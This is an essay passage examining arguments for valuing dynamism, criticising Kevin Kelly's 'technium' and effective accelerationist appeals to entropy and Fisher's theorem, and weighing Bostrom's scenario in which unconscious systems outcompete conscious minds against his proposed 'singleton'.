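Kevin Kelly, a writer at WIRED magazine, comes close to valuing dynamism in itself. He argues that the whole system of technology, which he calls the "technium", has long-term directions. The list of these on his website, The Technium, includes greater diversity, complexity, freedom and capacity to evolve, and ends with playing "the infinite game".

The Technium's *Increasing Diversity* traces the trend toward diversity back to long before technology. The first stars turned hydrogen and helium into dozens of heavier elements. When some of those stars exploded, later stars formed from the debris and made more elements, until there were about a hundred stable ones.

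This is a history of generic variety, since nobody was there to benefit from the elements. Even if diversity has always risen, that does not show the rise is good. In *What Technology Wants*, a review of Kelly's book, Reagle notes that Kelly concedes his belief in inherent evolutionary progress is unorthodox. A review in American Scientist questions whether everything on Kelly's list can increase together, for instance whether greater complexity makes things more efficient. If two of the directions conflict, someone has to decide which matters more, and the trend does not settle that.

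Kelly argues that people should welcome more technology because of what it gives them. In an interview with On Being, he says there is a moral obligation to increase technology because it gives everyone who is born more options and possibilities. He told the broadcaster WPSU that technology gives people choices rather than happiness. In a passage from his book, he treats expanding the options of others as the "inherent good" towards which people should steer inventions. Like Carter's case for freedom of choice, this argument applies only where there is somebody to choose.

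### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism is a movement that wants technology and the economy to advance faster. One of its founders writes under the name Beff Jezos. Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from physics:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more usable energy and converts it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Jezos takes this principle, called dissipative adaptation, from the work of Jeremy England.
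2. Living things do this well and copy themselves, so the universe favours them.
3. Intelligence helps living things to find more energy, and becomes conscious once it is complex enough.
4. Companies, states and markets do the same thing on a larger scale.
5. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Even if the first four steps are all true, they give no reason to accept the fifth. A commenter on the post imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. The amount of energy a future converts into entropy is also a poor measure of its worth, since a heater in an empty building can convert as much as a full concert hall. Jezos also wants larger and smarter civilisations, but he needs a reason to value size and intelligence, and the physics of entropy does not provide one.

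He also appeals to the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half the members of a population make 0.9 copies of themselves per round and half make 1.1. After one round, the average rises from 1 to 1.01. With 0.5 and 1.5 copies, it rises to 1.25. Jezos concludes that societies should protect variation and avoid central control.

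However, selection uses up the variation that drives it. In the second example, the faster kind makes up 75% of the population after one round and 90% after two. Unless new kinds keep appearing, the result is a monoculture. Fitness in this calculation also means only the rate of copying. If the slower kind were conscious minds and the faster kind unconscious software, average fitness would rise just as quickly while the conscious minds disappeared.

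Jezos tells readers not to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because he expects it to lose out to conscious intelligence. He offers no evidence for this beyond his view that consciousness emerges with enough complexity. If he is wrong, he might not welcome the result, since *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports him as saying that a world with less consciousness would have less value.

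### Could evolution leave nobody to benefit?

The outsourcing story behind Unfelt Invention describes this risk. Bostrom calls it "Panglossian" to believe that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now. He doubts this for two reasons. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone evolved to think about it, people on the remaining planets would still see a long record of success. And even if past progress was no accident, the conditions that produced it may not last.

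His story needs several assumptions:

- People can run minds as software and divide them into parts that work well in other combinations.
- Whole conscious minds cost more than unconscious systems that do the same work.
- Competition continues long enough for differences in efficiency to add up.
- Nobody changes the rules so that conscious minds can keep up.

If competition lasts, a small difference in growth rate is enough to leave conscious minds vastly outnumbered. If unconscious systems and conscious minds start in equal numbers, and the unconscious systems multiply 1% faster in each generation, they will outnumber conscious minds by about 21,000 to 1 after a thousand generations.

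The other assumptions are less secure. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient systems might be bundles of abilities much like human minds, because a module for mathematics may have to fit the module for language, but he sees no reason to be confident of this. Jezos would reject the assumption about cost. Bostrom himself says there is no strong reason to think that evolution will or won't take such a course by default.

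Play and consciousness might survive because they are good for showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, and people may write poetry or dance partly to display their abilities. Bostrom doubts that this would protect play and consciousness, because uploads need no mates and auditors might inspect their abilities directly. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, as when rival chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed their own wealth.

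Consciousness might also survive without enjoyment. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are conscious but spend their time on repetitive drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Competition makes their work ever more efficient but doesn't give them a life they have reason to value.

### Who would do the steering?

Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, an alliance or even a shared moral code. A singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, so that living well would no longer put anyone at a disadvantage. He thinks a single country could not do this for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it.

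Jezos is drawn to nearly the opposite arrangement, an "archipelago" of small states that compete for members and capital. Postrel also prefers competing sets of rules. If Bostrom's assumptions hold, such competition recreates the problem, since capital will move to the states that do least to protect conscious minds. If his assumptions don't hold, competition may be the best way to find out which rules work.

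The case against steering is partly about knowledge. Jezos argues that controllers get incomplete information and rely on models simple enough for people to understand. He also argues that corruption at the top of a hierarchy spreads to everything below. Postrel adds that technocrats are never neutral about values. She complains that the American consumer safety commission considers safety but ignores fun when it evaluates toys. A singleton would have to decide which minds and activities deserved support, and if it overlooked something important, people might have no rival society to learn from.

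Bostrom accepts part of this. One way to keep out dangerous competitors would be to ban individual experiment and all reorganisation of society, but he thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. He also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, though he says it could instead be a minimal structure that allowed experiments and stepped in only when one turned out to be dangerous. But even a minimal singleton would have to withstand every later challenge to do its job, which would make it hard to remove if it went wrong.

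The case for accepting the risk of a permanent tyranny depends partly on how well conscious minds would do under competition. It is weak for someone who expects them to do well, and much stronger for someone who thinks they would survive only as a luxury that gives no competitive advantage.

### Change with nobody there

Unfelt Invention has endless invention and no welfare, which makes it the opposite of the happy world with nothing left to discover.

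| Reason to value dynamism | What it adds to Unfelt Invention | What the happy world lacks |
|---|---|---|
| It helps people find what they value | Nothing | Nothing, if people have found it |
| Striving is part of a good life | Nothing | Nothing, if people still have challenges |
| It is itself what makes a future good | Almost everything | Almost everything |

Anyone who thinks dynamism is what makes a future good must prefer the unconscious machines to the happy people in Unfelt Invention. The case doesn't count against the claims that dynamism is useful and that striving is part of a good life, because according to both, change is valuable for what it does in conscious lives.

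A defender of dynamism could claim only that dynamism is one good among several. She could then prefer the happy people while still counting the machines' inventions as worth something. But she would have to say how much happiness she would give up for more discoveries that nobody will ever know about. Kelly's appeal to people's options and the remark about consciousness attributed to Jezos suggest that neither would give up much.
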